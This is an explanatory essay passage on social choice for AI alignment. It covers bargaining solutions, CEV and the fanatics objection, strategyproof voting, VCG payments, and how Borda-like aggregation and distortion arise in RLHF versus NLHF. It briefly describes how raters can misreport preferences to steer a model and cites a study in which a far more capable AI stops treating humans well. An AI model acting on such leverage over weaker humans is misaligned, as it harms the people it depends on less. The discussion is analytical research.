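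*u*₁^*B*₁ × *u*₂^*B*₂ × … × *u*ₙ^*B*ₙ

For example, two residents, one with $20 to spend and the other with $10, might divide 90 square feet of storage. The space sells for 33 cents per square foot, so they get 60 and 30 square feet. Maximising the product with exponents of 20 and 10 gives the same division. This result doesn't depend on how badly either wants the space. With several kinds of goods, people's preferences affect what they buy, but their overall influence still comes from their budgets.

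Xu and colleagues point out that the result also stays the same if we replace one buyer with two who have identical tastes and share the original budget. Doubling a person's budget is therefore like adding a second person who wants the same things. Using equal exponents amounts to giving everyone the same budget, which is a choice about fairness that doesn't follow from the mathematics. If the exponents came from bank balances, rich residents would count as several people.

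The storage example doesn't cover the residents' main decision, because they share whatever they build. Economists use a Lindahl equilibrium to extend the idea to shared projects. Each person faces their own prices for the projects, and everyone chooses the same spending plan at those prices. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) credits Fain and colleagues with showing in 2016 that finding this equilibrium is equivalent to maximising the budget-weighted Nash product, as long as no project has a funding cap.

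Suppose the house spends $1,000 a year on upkeep, and three residents care only about the garden while two care only about the stairs. With equal weights, the Nash product is highest when $600 goes to the garden and $400 to the stairs. If the two who care about the stairs each have weight 3 and the others have weight 1, the stairs get $667. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) shows that, in general, if some percentage of people care only about certain projects, maximizing the Nash product gives those projects at least that percentage of the money. Of the rules compared there, only the Nash product gives people a proper incentive to contribute their own money.

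The equivalence fails when projects have funding caps, and the Nash product then loses its fairness properties. A lift has a fixed price and is useless if only partly funded, so the argument from markets supports using the product to divide the upkeep budget but not to choose a building plan. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, study a broader set of group decisions with equal budgets. They find that the result is always the Nash solution to some bargaining problem, but that problem may include outcomes the group can't choose.

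### Garrabrant's case for products

In *Geometric Rationality* (2022), Scott Garrabrant, who studies the mathematical theory of agents, argues for multiplying people's utilities rather than adding them. The argument begins, like Harsanyi's, with someone who doesn't know which member of society they will be. To maximise their average utility, they need the probability of being each person and a common unit of utility. To protect themselves against the worst case, they need a common unit and a meaningful zero. Garrabrant sees no good way to find the common unit. The Nash product doesn't need one. It needs only the probabilities, which become the exponents, and the zeros, which become the fallbacks.

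*The Geometric Expectation*, part of the same series, describes Nash bargaining as maximising the geometric mean of the utilities a person might turn out to have. For five equally likely people, this mean is the fifth root of the product of their utilities, so the three plans get the same scores as they did under the earlier welfare formula at *ρ* = 1.

Garrabrant adds that if everybody can gain and lotteries are possible, we can always choose units so that the Nash solution maximizes the utilitarian sum and also satisfies maximin. In the house, we can divide the three terrace supporters' numbers by 3 and the other two residents' by 5. The stairlift plan is then worth 1 to everyone, for a total of 5. The lift also totals 5 but is worth only 1/3 to some people. The terrace totals 4.4. So no plan has a higher total than the stairlift plan, and none does more for the worst-off.

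We chose those units to make the winner worth 1 to everybody, so we can't use them to tell whether a resident who can't reach the bathroom gains more than one who would like to sit outside. The argument is therefore most convincing for a group that has no evidence about who gains more. In Garrabrant's version, somebody still has to choose the zeros, and a bad choice can be disastrous.

### A parliament for humanity

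Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004. The idea is that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wished to be. People might still disagree under these conditions, so the AI would need a way to settle their differences.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) examines a version that uses a parliament, described in a 2016 entry on the website Arbital that builds on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. They must negotiate as if a lottery would decide the vote, with an option that has 1% of the votes having a 1% chance of winning. This protects minorities, because otherwise a bare majority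 could do anything it liked to everyone else. It also makes each delegate's fallback a lottery in which any one person might get to decide everything.

Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. We can put numbers on this with an example that Yudkowsky gave. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics, and everyone else values a wonderful future at 1, nothing at 0 and the fanatics' hell at −100. Without a deal, the other 99% expect

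0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The others would therefore be slightly better off letting the fanatics have all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. If the fanatics could create a hell worth −1,000, the others would expect about −9 and would even accept a milder punishment worth −8 instead. People thus get more when they want to inflict worse harm. Refusing to give in to blackmail wouldn't help, because the fanatics aren't bluffing.

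Yudkowsky accepted the objection. In a note quoted in a comment on Cederborg's post, he calls it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator" as the baseline for negotiation. If the baseline were instead a world in which the AI did nothing, the fanatics couldn't bargain by offering to spare the others from hell, because the others wouldn't be facing it.

Cederborg would rather change which preferences count. The AI would ignore a preference about another person unless the preference showed concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI counting it. This is milder than Dworkin's proposal to leave out all external preferences, because it keeps the kind ones. Cederborg's 2025 follow-up, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, extends the objection to any AI that does what a group wants, since one person has almost no influence over what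 billions of others want to do to them.

Cederborg's rule would stop the fanatics, but it would be hard to apply to ordinary conflicts. Someone who votes for the terrace has a preference about the garden, not about her housemates, even if the vote leaves two of them stuck downstairs. The rule would let her preference count, so the group would still need a way to weigh the two sides.

### Realistic and fair fallbacks

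A realistic fallback matters because people can leave the negotiation. One commenter on Cederborg's post argues that negotiations work only if every party prefers the likely result to its best alternative, which for a powerful country may include force. Another worries that excluding people from an AI's goals could start a war, but thinks fanatics are unpopular enough to exclude safely. Cederborg replies that a plan that gives extra power to people who want to hurt others is itself politically impossible.

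The objection to realism is that it rewards whoever can do without the others or can hurt them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an extreme version of this, in which humans bargain with an AI. Exchange alone keeps the relationship good for both sides in 36.8% of the cases it tests. Once the AI has little need of humans, the relationship stays good for them only if the AI's concern for them is almost complete. This holds under all three bargaining solutions the paper compares, so switching between them wouldn't protect the weaker side.

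*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that designers must specify a fallback for each agent but usually leave it implicit. Research on AI negotiators tends to take each side's alternatives as given. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, for example, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) aim to maximize the Nash product while guaranteeing each party at least its outside option.

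The house agent could use two fallbacks. It could exclude any plan that gives someone less than they could really get by leaving, but measure everyone's gains from a world in which the house builds nothing and nobody harms anyone. The stairlift plan then wins with a score of 675 in every row of the fallback table. It gives the two residents 5 each, so they wouldn't leave for an alternative worth 4, and it gives the terrace supporters 3 each, so they wouldn't leave for one worth 2.5. Threatening to play drums doesn't change the result. This method only works if the residents let the agent choose the baseline. Two countries bargaining over a powerful AI system, as in Critch's example, have no agent with that authority, so the one with the better alternative can hold out for more.

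## Preventing exaggeration

All the rules so far rely on what people report, and people can lie. Suppose the house agent adds up scores from 0 to 10, and each terrace supporter reports 10 for the terrace and 0 for the other plans. The totals are then 32 for the terrace, 20 for the lift and 10 for the stairlift plan, so the terrace wins and each supporter gets 4 units of utility instead of the 1 she would get from the lift. The other two residents can't prevent this, because they have already given the lift the highest possible score.

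A common scale doesn't prevent exaggeration. Under range normalisation, if everyone reports honestly, the terrace wins with a total of 3 against 2.89 for the stairlift plan. If the two residents who struggle with the stairs claim to like the stairlift plan as much as the lift, the plan's total rises to 4, so it wins and they get 5 units each instead of 1.

People can manipulate rankings too. Under the Borda rule, the terrace gets 6 points, the stairlift plan 5 and the lift 4. The two can make the stairlift plan win with 7 points by ranking it first. The terrace supporters can then win again by pretending to prefer the lift to the stairlift plan. Lederer points out in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) that such contests are unfair because some people have more resources for finding out how others will vote.

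### Why honest rules ignore intensity

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more options, a strategyproof voting rule without randomness either always picks one particular person's favourite or has some option it can never pick. A majority vote between two plans is strategyproof, but the residents would first have to remove the third plan, and they could manipulate that decision.

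The theorem is about rankings, but asking residents for scores instead doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a rule picked the stairlift plan when a resident scored the terrace, stairlift plan and lift at 4, 3 and 1, but picked the lift when she scored them at 4, 2 and 1. A resident whose true values were 4, 2 and 1 would then report 4, 3 and 1 to get the stairlift plan, which she prefers to the lift. A strategyproof rule without randomness must therefore pick the same plan when a resident's scores change but their order doesn't.

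Allowing lotteries makes slightly more strategyproof rules possible. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that if a strategyproof rule uses rankings and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one person, with chances fixed in advance, and picks that person's favourite.

Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that the same is true when people report cardinal utilities. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. The proof assumes at least three options, that everyone has a single favourite, and that the rule respects unanimity, meaning that an option everyone likes best is certain to win.

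Dutta and colleagues start their proof with two people. Suppose Ann likes the terrace best, while Beth likes the lift best and the terrace almost as much. Beth could get the terrace for certain by calling it her favourite. An honest report must be at least as good for her, so nearly all the probability has to go to the terrace and the lift. The numbers Ann gives to options other than the terrace can't affect how the rule divides that probability, because she would always report whichever numbers gave the terrace the largest share. The proof then extends this result to all utilities, and then to any number of people.

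In the house, a random dictatorship with equal chances picks the terrace 60% of the time and the lift 40% of the time. The average total is 17.6, compared with 23 for the lift. The lift's chance would still be 40% whether it were worth 1,000 to each of its supporters or only 3, as in the house next door. The stairlift plan has no chance, because it is nobody's favourite. Dutta and colleagues give an extreme example in which 1,000 people have different favourites but the same second choice, and a random dictatorship never picks that second choice.

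The agent can learn more about intensity if it uses a rule that gives up unanimity. It could pick a resident at random and let her choose between getting her second choice for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of her favourite and a 30% chance of nothing. A terrace supporter would take her second choice, the stairlift plan, because it is worth 3 to her and the gamble is worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A lift supporter would gamble, because the gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to her and her second choice is worth only 5. Nobody has a reason to lie, and the average total rises slightly, to 17.84. But if all five residents wanted the lift this badly, they would still have a 30% chance of getting nothing.

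Lederer keeps unanimity and instead accepts that some people can gain by lying. One such rule picks a plan if all but *k* people put it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly chosen person. Under this rule, a person cannot gain by lying if the gap between their first and second choices is at least *k* times the gap between their second and last.

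With *k* = 1, this covers the two lift supporters, whose gaps are 5 and 4, but not the terrace supporters, whose gaps are 1 and 2. Suppose three other residents put the stairlift plan first and one puts the lift first. A terrace supporter expects 2.8 if she is honest, but she can get 3 by putting the stairlift plan first, because it then wins outright. Lederer also proves that if a rule gives people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options no reason to lie, and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it cannot be much more decisive than a random dictatorship.

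### Charging people for their influence

People have less reason to exaggerate if it costs them something. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, each person says what every plan is worth to them in money, and the plan with the highest total wins. Each person then pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, gives the formula, which in words is

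payment = (the most the others could have had without you) − (what the others get from the chosen plan)

In the house, suppose each unit of utility is worth $1 to everyone. The lift wins with $23.

| Resident | Others' best total without her | Others' total from the lift | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who manage the stairs | $22, from the lift | $22 | $0 |
| Each of the two who struggle with the stairs | $14, from the stairlift plan | $13 | $1 |

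A resident's gain after payment is her true value for the chosen plan, plus the others' reported value for it, minus an amount she can't affect. She therefore wants the agent to pick the plan with the highest sum of her true value and the others' reports, and it does so if she tells the truth. If one terrace supporter reports $14 for the terrace instead of $4, the terrace wins by $24 to $23. But she pays $22 − $10 = $12 for a terrace worth $4 to her, so she loses $8. If she had been honest, she would have gained $1 from the lift.

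The agent can't simply share the two $1 payments among the residents, because that would reward exaggeration. Each resident would get 40 cents if everyone reported honestly. Suppose a terrace supporter claimed that the terrace was worth $6 to her instead of $3. The lift would still win, but each lift supporter would have to pay $4, so everyone's share would rise to $1.60 and she would gain $1.20 by lying.

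Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no strategyproof scheme can always pick the option with the highest total and also keep all the money within the group, according to Nath and Sandholm's *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*. The residents could give the $2 to a charity, as long as none of them cares about the charity.

They could also return some of the money through refunds that don't depend on the recipient's own report. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) describes one such refund, proposed by Ruggiero Cavallo. Each person gets an equal share of the smallest total payment that any report of theirs could have produced, given everyone else's reports. In the house this returns nothing, because each resident could have reported numbers that made everyone's payment zero.

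Nath and Sandholm prove that if all the money stays in the group, a scheme without randomness that treats the options alike must ignore at least one person's preferences. That person, whom they call a "sink", receives the others' payments. The lift still wins if the sink is a terrace supporter, but if the sink is a lift supporter, the stairlift plan wins with a true total of 19. Drawing the sink at random gives an average of 21.4, much better than a random dictatorship. The worst-case loss per person shrinks in proportion as the group grows.

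For the simpler decision of whether to build a single project, Guo proves that a large group can keep nearly all of the benefit, whatever values people report. The previous best guarantee was about half. Guo calculates the refunds by estimating each person's report from the other reports, then estimating the error in that estimate, and so on. The upper bound on the loss shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log log *n* for *n* people. This factor is 0.38 for a million people and still 0.30 for a trillion. Guo also doesn't require everyone to end up better off, so some people might pay more than they gain.

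Payments also favour the rich, as willingness to pay does. If a dollar again matters five times as much to the two lift supporters as to the others, honest reports total $1,240 for the terrace, $1,100 for the stairlift plan and $700 for the lift. The terrace wins, although it has the lowest total utility, and nobody pays anything.

The scheme is also vulnerable to groups who lie together. In the original example, if all three terrace supporters report $14 for the terrace, it wins, and each pays nothing because the terrace would have won without her report. The same lie would cost one of them $12 if she told it alone.

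### Rationing strong reports

If the residents make many decisions together, they can limit exaggeration without money. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) describes two people choosing between *a* and *b*. Each person's preference for *b* over *a* is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. If they disagree, the person who cares more should win. But with only one decision, both will claim to care a lot.

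Now suppose they face 100 such decisions. Each person must report −2 on exactly 25 of them, −1 on 25, 1 on 25 and 2 on 25, and the agent treats the reports as true. Someone who marks a weak preference as strong must mark a strong one as weak, and so loses influence where she cares more. She loses more than she gains from this, as long as she expects the other person to report in much the same way on both decisions. Quadratic voting also makes people choose where to use their influence, but a quota fixes how often they can claim to care a lot.

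The quota forces some false reports, because people's real preferences won't fit it exactly. On average, about 7 of 100 reports have to be false, or at least 1.3 of 4. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of decisions grows, the share of forced false reports approaches zero and the results approach those of the rule the group would use if everyone were honest. People who coordinate their lies also gain less as the number of decisions grows.

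*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a detail of the original theorem, which said that people would tell as few lies as the quota allowed. Sometimes they prefer to tell more. Suppose someone's true preferences on three decisions are of types A, A and B, and she must report A, B and C once each. She could report A, C, B, with only one lie. But if reporting C on the second decision would lead to a terrible result for her, she will report A, B, C, with two lies. The number of lies still becomes negligible as more decisions are added, so the main result holds.

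The theorem assumes that people's preferences on different decisions are independent and that the designer knows how often each person feels strongly. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy in the house. If the two residents with bad knees feel strongly about half of all decisions but may say so on only a quarter, they have to understate half of their strong preferences. The agent could give them a larger quota, but then everyone would have a reason to exaggerate how often they feel strongly. A quota also can't help with a one-time decision, such as whether to build a lift. It would work better for frequent decisions of similar importance, such as who gets the kitchen each evening.

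### Raters who want to steer a model

People who compare chatbot answers for RLHF may also want to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, described here in terms of detail and politeness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both. Answer B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on politeness. One rater cares only about detail and another only about politeness, so A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to 1/2 and B wins. Her own utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

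Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two existing training methods, one that maximises average utility and one that maximises the lowest utility. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can remove nearly all of the benefit of the first method. Strategyproof methods give raters no incentive to misreport their preferences, but they can also perform badly. The researchers use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* raters, any such method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare (1% with 100 raters), however much data it has.

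One proposed method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature and takes the median for every feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. A rater who is already above the median can't move it by exaggerating. For example, if five raters give politeness weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the median is 0.3. If the last rater claims 9 instead, the median stays at 0.3, but the average rises from 0.38 to 2.

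This method is only approximately strategyproof, although the possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater compares more answers. It also requires a model that can adjust every feature independently. For example, the model must be able to make answers more polite without making them less detailed.

A median also discards intensity. In the choice between the terrace and the lift, the residents' preferences for the terrace are 3, 3, 3, −9 and −9. The average is −1.8, which favours the lift, but the median is 3, which favours the terrace. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the highest welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median being close to the average, so it guarantees little when a minority has much more at stake than everyone else.

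Wojtowicz and colleagues find more rules that give raters no reason to misreport their preferences. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, which excludes some of the preferences that Hylland's theorem allows. A developer can then hold a separate vote on every choice between two answers, counting only which answer each rater prefers. This method is strategyproof, and random dictatorships are a special case of it.

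They also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, becomes such a vote if raters always choose the answer they prefer and if training and real use involve the same mix of questions. This is consistent with the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study methods that estimate each rater's utilities separately and can therefore reward exaggerated numbers. In pooled RLHF, a comparison counts the same however strongly the rater feels.

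Real raters are less consistent, which leaves some room for manipulation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weak preference gains influence by always choosing her favourite. This dishonesty helps people with strong preferences less, because they already choose their favourite almost every time.

Strategyproof voting can still be very bad for a minority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the welfare that could be achieved when a few people strongly want something that most people weakly oppose. They find only limited losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, because people's preferences didn't follow this pattern.

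These results concern what raters could gain by lying, not how often they lie. Paid raters who will never use a model have little reason to steer it, so carelessness is probably a more common problem. Stanford's chapter describes a scheme that gave students marks for grading each other's work accurately. A student who gave everybody 80% could get an accuracy score of 96%.

People with more at stake do behave strategically. The same chapter reports that companies in radio spectrum auctions held back bids to keep prices low and used bids to signal to one another. Colorado lawmakers also seem to have withheld quadratic votes from bills they expected to pass. Developers should therefore worry more about organised groups, such as a political campaign or a company whose products a chatbot might recommend, than about ordinary paid raters.

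### One person with several accounts

Strategyproofness assumes a fixed list of people, so it doesn't protect against someone who joins more than once. A random dictatorship is strategyproof, but if one lift supporter opens three extra accounts and reports her true preferences from each, the lift's chance rises from 2 in 5 to 5 in 8.

Extra accounts also defeat VCG payments, because they let one person do what otherwise takes several people working together. Suppose a terrace supporter reports $14 for the terrace and opens a second account that reports $14 for the terrace and nothing for the other plans. The terrace wins by $38 to $23. Neither account pays anything, because the terrace would still have won if either account alone were removed.

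Wei Dai raised a more extreme version of this problem in a 2010 forum post, in which a person gains weight in a collective decision by making copies of themselves. Humans can't copy themselves, but anyone can run a thousand copies of an AI agent. If each agent gets a vote, whoever can pay for more agents gets more votes, so votes should belong to the people the agents represent.

Maximin is unusual in that duplicating an honest voter doesn't affect the result, because a second person with the same utilities never changes the lowest utility. But one fake account that claims to be miserable under every plan except the terrace could decide the vote.

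As with quadratic voting, the best protection is to check that each account belongs to a different person. This is easy in a house with five residents and much harder in an online consultation, where checks can put off people who want privacy. Replacing names with random labels helps, but only if each label belongs to a verified person rather than just an account.

### Finding manipulation in the data

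Each kind of manipulation leaves different signs, but most of them also have innocent explanations.

| Problem | What the data would show | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated scores | Many scores of 0 and 10, especially after people learn how the agent counts them | People really do feel strongly |
| False rankings | People rank the main rival of their favourite last, but rate it well in a private survey | They changed their minds |
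| Joint lying under VCG | Several people's values rise together while their payments fall to zero | A new fact made the plan more attractive to all of them |
| Attempts to raise refunds | People who pay nothing report higher values for the runner-up | They like the runner-up more than before |
| Misuse of a quota | People mark close votes as strong, even when they rated those issues as minor | The close votes happened to matter more |
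| A rater steering a model | Removing one rater changes the model a lot, or a rater is far more consistent than in an earlier test | The rater has unusual but sincere views |
| Duplicate accounts | Accounts opened close together give nearly identical answers at similar times | Friends or housemates agree |

A designer can also check before the vote whether anyone could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes regret, the most a person could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay the same. If the agent adds up unlimited scores, a terrace supporter's regret is 3, because reporting 14 gets her a terrace worth 4 instead of a lift worth 1.

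According to the review, computer searches can underestimate regret when the rule is a trained neural network. A search can also underestimate regret in the house. If it tried terrace scores only up to 12, it would find no profitable lie, because the lift would still win by 23 to 22.

The designer could test whether people exaggerate by telling a random half of the participants that their answers will affect the decision and the other half that theirs are only for research. If the first half gave much more extreme answers, exaggeration would be a likely cause, though some people may just think harder when their answers count.

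## Training one model on the comparisons of many people

Even if every rater is honest, a developer has to use thousands of people's comparisons to train one chatbot. The house agent could interview five residents, but the developer usually has only a large set of choices between pairs of answers, often anonymous. The standard training method amounts to a voting rule that takes little account of how much people care.

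### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF begins with a language model that can already answer questions reasonably well. The developer then takes three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices from many people.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that a person will choose one answer over the other. Training adjusts the scores until they make people's actual choices as likely as possible.
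3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the answers it gave at the start.

If the penalty has strength *τ* (tau), *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, and training works perfectly, the chatbot ends up giving *y* with a probability proportional to

(starting probability of *y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/*τ*)

Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and fits the chatbot's own probabilities to the comparisons. In theory, DPO produces the same chatbot as training with a reward model, so the results below apply to both methods.

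### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

In step 2, the developer fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as though a single person had made them all. Suppose there is plenty of data and each answer can have any score. Training stops when no small change to any score would improve the fit. For each answer *y*, this happens when

average predicted win rate of *y* = average actual win rate of *y*

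where both averages run over the answers that people compare with *y*. If the prediction were too low, raising *r*(*y*) would improve the fit, and if it were too high, lowering *r*(*y*) would. An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, along the same curve for every answer. So the answers with the highest actual win rates must get the highest scores. Ranking options by their average win rate is the Borda rule.

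Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on tournament results. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out its consequence for RLHF.

We can treat the three building plans as answers to the question of what the house should build, and the five residents as raters. If everyone always chooses the plan they prefer, the Borda rule puts the terrace first and the lift last, as we saw earlier. The fitted scores are 0.27 for the terrace, 0 for the stairlift plan and −0.27 for the lift, although the lift has the highest total utility.

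Step 3 then exaggerates the result. If the chatbot starts equally likely to recommend each plan and *τ* is 1, it ends up recommending the terrace 43% of the time. If *τ* is 0.1, it recommends the terrace 93% of the time and the lift 0.4% of the time, although two of the five raters like the lift best.

Real raters are less consistent, which helps a little. The last column of the table assumes that the residents choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their utilities for the plans.

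| Plan | Total utility | Average win rate if people always choose the plan they prefer | Average win rate if they choose by Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrace | 14 | 60% | 50.9% |
| Stairlift with small terrace | 19 | 50% | 54.3% |
| Lift | 23 | 40% | 44.9% |

The terrace supporters prefer the terrace to the stairlift plan by only 1 unit, so they often pick the stairlift plan by chance, and it wins overall. The lift still comes last. Its two supporters already choose it almost every time, so its win rate would hardly rise if they cared even more.

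Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This is reasonable for choosing the stairlift plan, but it can also produce bland answers. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users want long summaries, a third want short ones and a third want medium ones. The first two groups value their favourite length at 4, a medium summary at 1 and the opposite length at 0. The third group values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, while medium summaries average 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons and gets the highest score.

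The Borda ranking also depends on which answers people compare. The same paper estimates utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car. "Not at all likely" has the highest average utility, but Borda's winner is a milder answer that none of the three groups likes best. A modest change in how often each answer appears in the comparisons gives a different Borda winner, even with unlimited data.

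### The loss that no method can avoid

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility training can lose. In its model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by *β* (beta). The higher *β* is, the more reliably people choose the answer they prefer. For example, if someone's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and their least favourite 0, and they would pick the least favourite over the favourite only 1% of the time, *β* is about 4.6. People can differ in how much they care overall, since one person's utilities may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 0.01.

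They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

which is close to *β*/2 when *β* is large. In other words, at *β* = 5 the best answer can be worth about 2.5 times as much, on average, as whatever the method picks.

The proof uses a population like this one. About 2.5% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The special answer therefore has an average utility of about 0.025, and each of the others has slightly less than 0.01. At *β* = 5, the small group chooses the special answer 99% of the time and everyone else rejects it 51% of the time, so the special answer wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair of answers is tied too. If there are hundreds of answers, the developer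 can only guess which one is special.

The same limit can still apply when each person makes several comparisons, which would let a method look for patterns in that person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that it applies to any method, including RLHF, that gives an answer no more than an average chance of being chosen if that answer loses to every rival.

The table shows the bounds when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. RLHF's worst case is higher than the value in the third column and no higher than the value in the fourth. For large *β*, it is at least about *β*, which is twice the unavoidable loss.

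| *β* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit on RLHF's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With the penalty, RLHF can do far worse. Suppose *β* is 5 and there are three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Nearly all comparisons include *c*, but the starting model almost never writes *c* and the penalty stops it from learning to, so in practice the chatbot must choose between *a* and *b*. Of the raters, 97% value *a* at 0.2, *b* at 0 and *c* at 1, while 3% value *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. The average utility is 0.194 for *a* and 0.03 for *b*. But *b* wins 3.6% of its comparisons with *c*, and *a* wins only 3.2%, so *b* gets the higher score. The chatbot learns to give *b*, which is worth less than a sixth as much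 as *a*. In a similar example with *β* = 10, the answer it learns to give is 500 times worse than the alternative.

The example only works because the answers people compare differ from the ones the chatbot tends to write. A developer can avoid this by asking people to compare typical answers from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does in that case.

RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the developer chooses the two answers in each pair together instead of drawing them independently. This could matter for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting the same formula to users' comparisons, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

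### Training by playing a game

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does achieve the lowest possible distortion. It uses a model that predicts which of any two answers people would prefer, rather than scoring each answer separately. Two versions of the chatbot then play a game in which each tries to write the answer people would prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither version can win more often by changing how it answers. A chatbot at equilibrium wins at least half the time against any other chatbot that stays as close to the starting model.

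Gölz and colleagues' proof is short. At *β* = 5, for any two chatbots *x* and *y*,

(share of comparisons that *x* wins) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 × (average utility of *x*) − 0.493 × (average utility of *y*)

This holds because straight lines can bound the Bradley–Terry curve from above and below, and averaging over people doesn't affect straight lines. Let *x* be the NLHF chatbot and *y* the chatbot with the highest average utility. The left side can't be negative, because *x* wins at least half the time. The average utility of *x* is therefore at least 0.493/1.25, or 39%, of the best possible. The corresponding ratio, 2.53, equals the unavoidable loss. The proof for RLHF has to use such a bound twice, so its guarantee is the square of this ratio. The guarantee for NLHF also holds with the penalty, and regardless of which answers people compare.

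NLHF still doesn't select the lift. If the residents always choose the plan they prefer, the terrace beats each rival by 3 to 2, so NLHF selects the terrace too. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the stairlift plan beats each rival, so NLHF selects the stairlift plan.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends NLHF because it respects majorities. In the paper's example, three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red gets 7 Borda points, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red although most people like blue best. Without green, RLHF would favour blue. NLHF picks blue either way. When majorities form a cycle, so that each colour loses to another, NLHF mixes the colours, whereas RLHF can favour one because of random variation in training.

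Whether blue is the better choice depends on how strongly people feel, which the ballots don't record. If the three barely prefer blue to red and the two strongly dislike blue, red has the higher total and RLHF is right to choose it, but only by luck. The average can also be high even when one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore studies whether one model can give NLHF's guarantee to many overlapping groups at once.

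### Overruling everyone

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own score. A real reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, so it computes each score from the answer's features. Luise Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that such a model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens.

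A version of their example has two features, detail and politeness, and a reward model that gives each a fixed weight. Three raters care equally about both features, and two raters only want less detail. They compare three answers:

- The first has 2 points for detail and 1 for politeness.
- The second has 1 point for each.
- The third has 0 for each.

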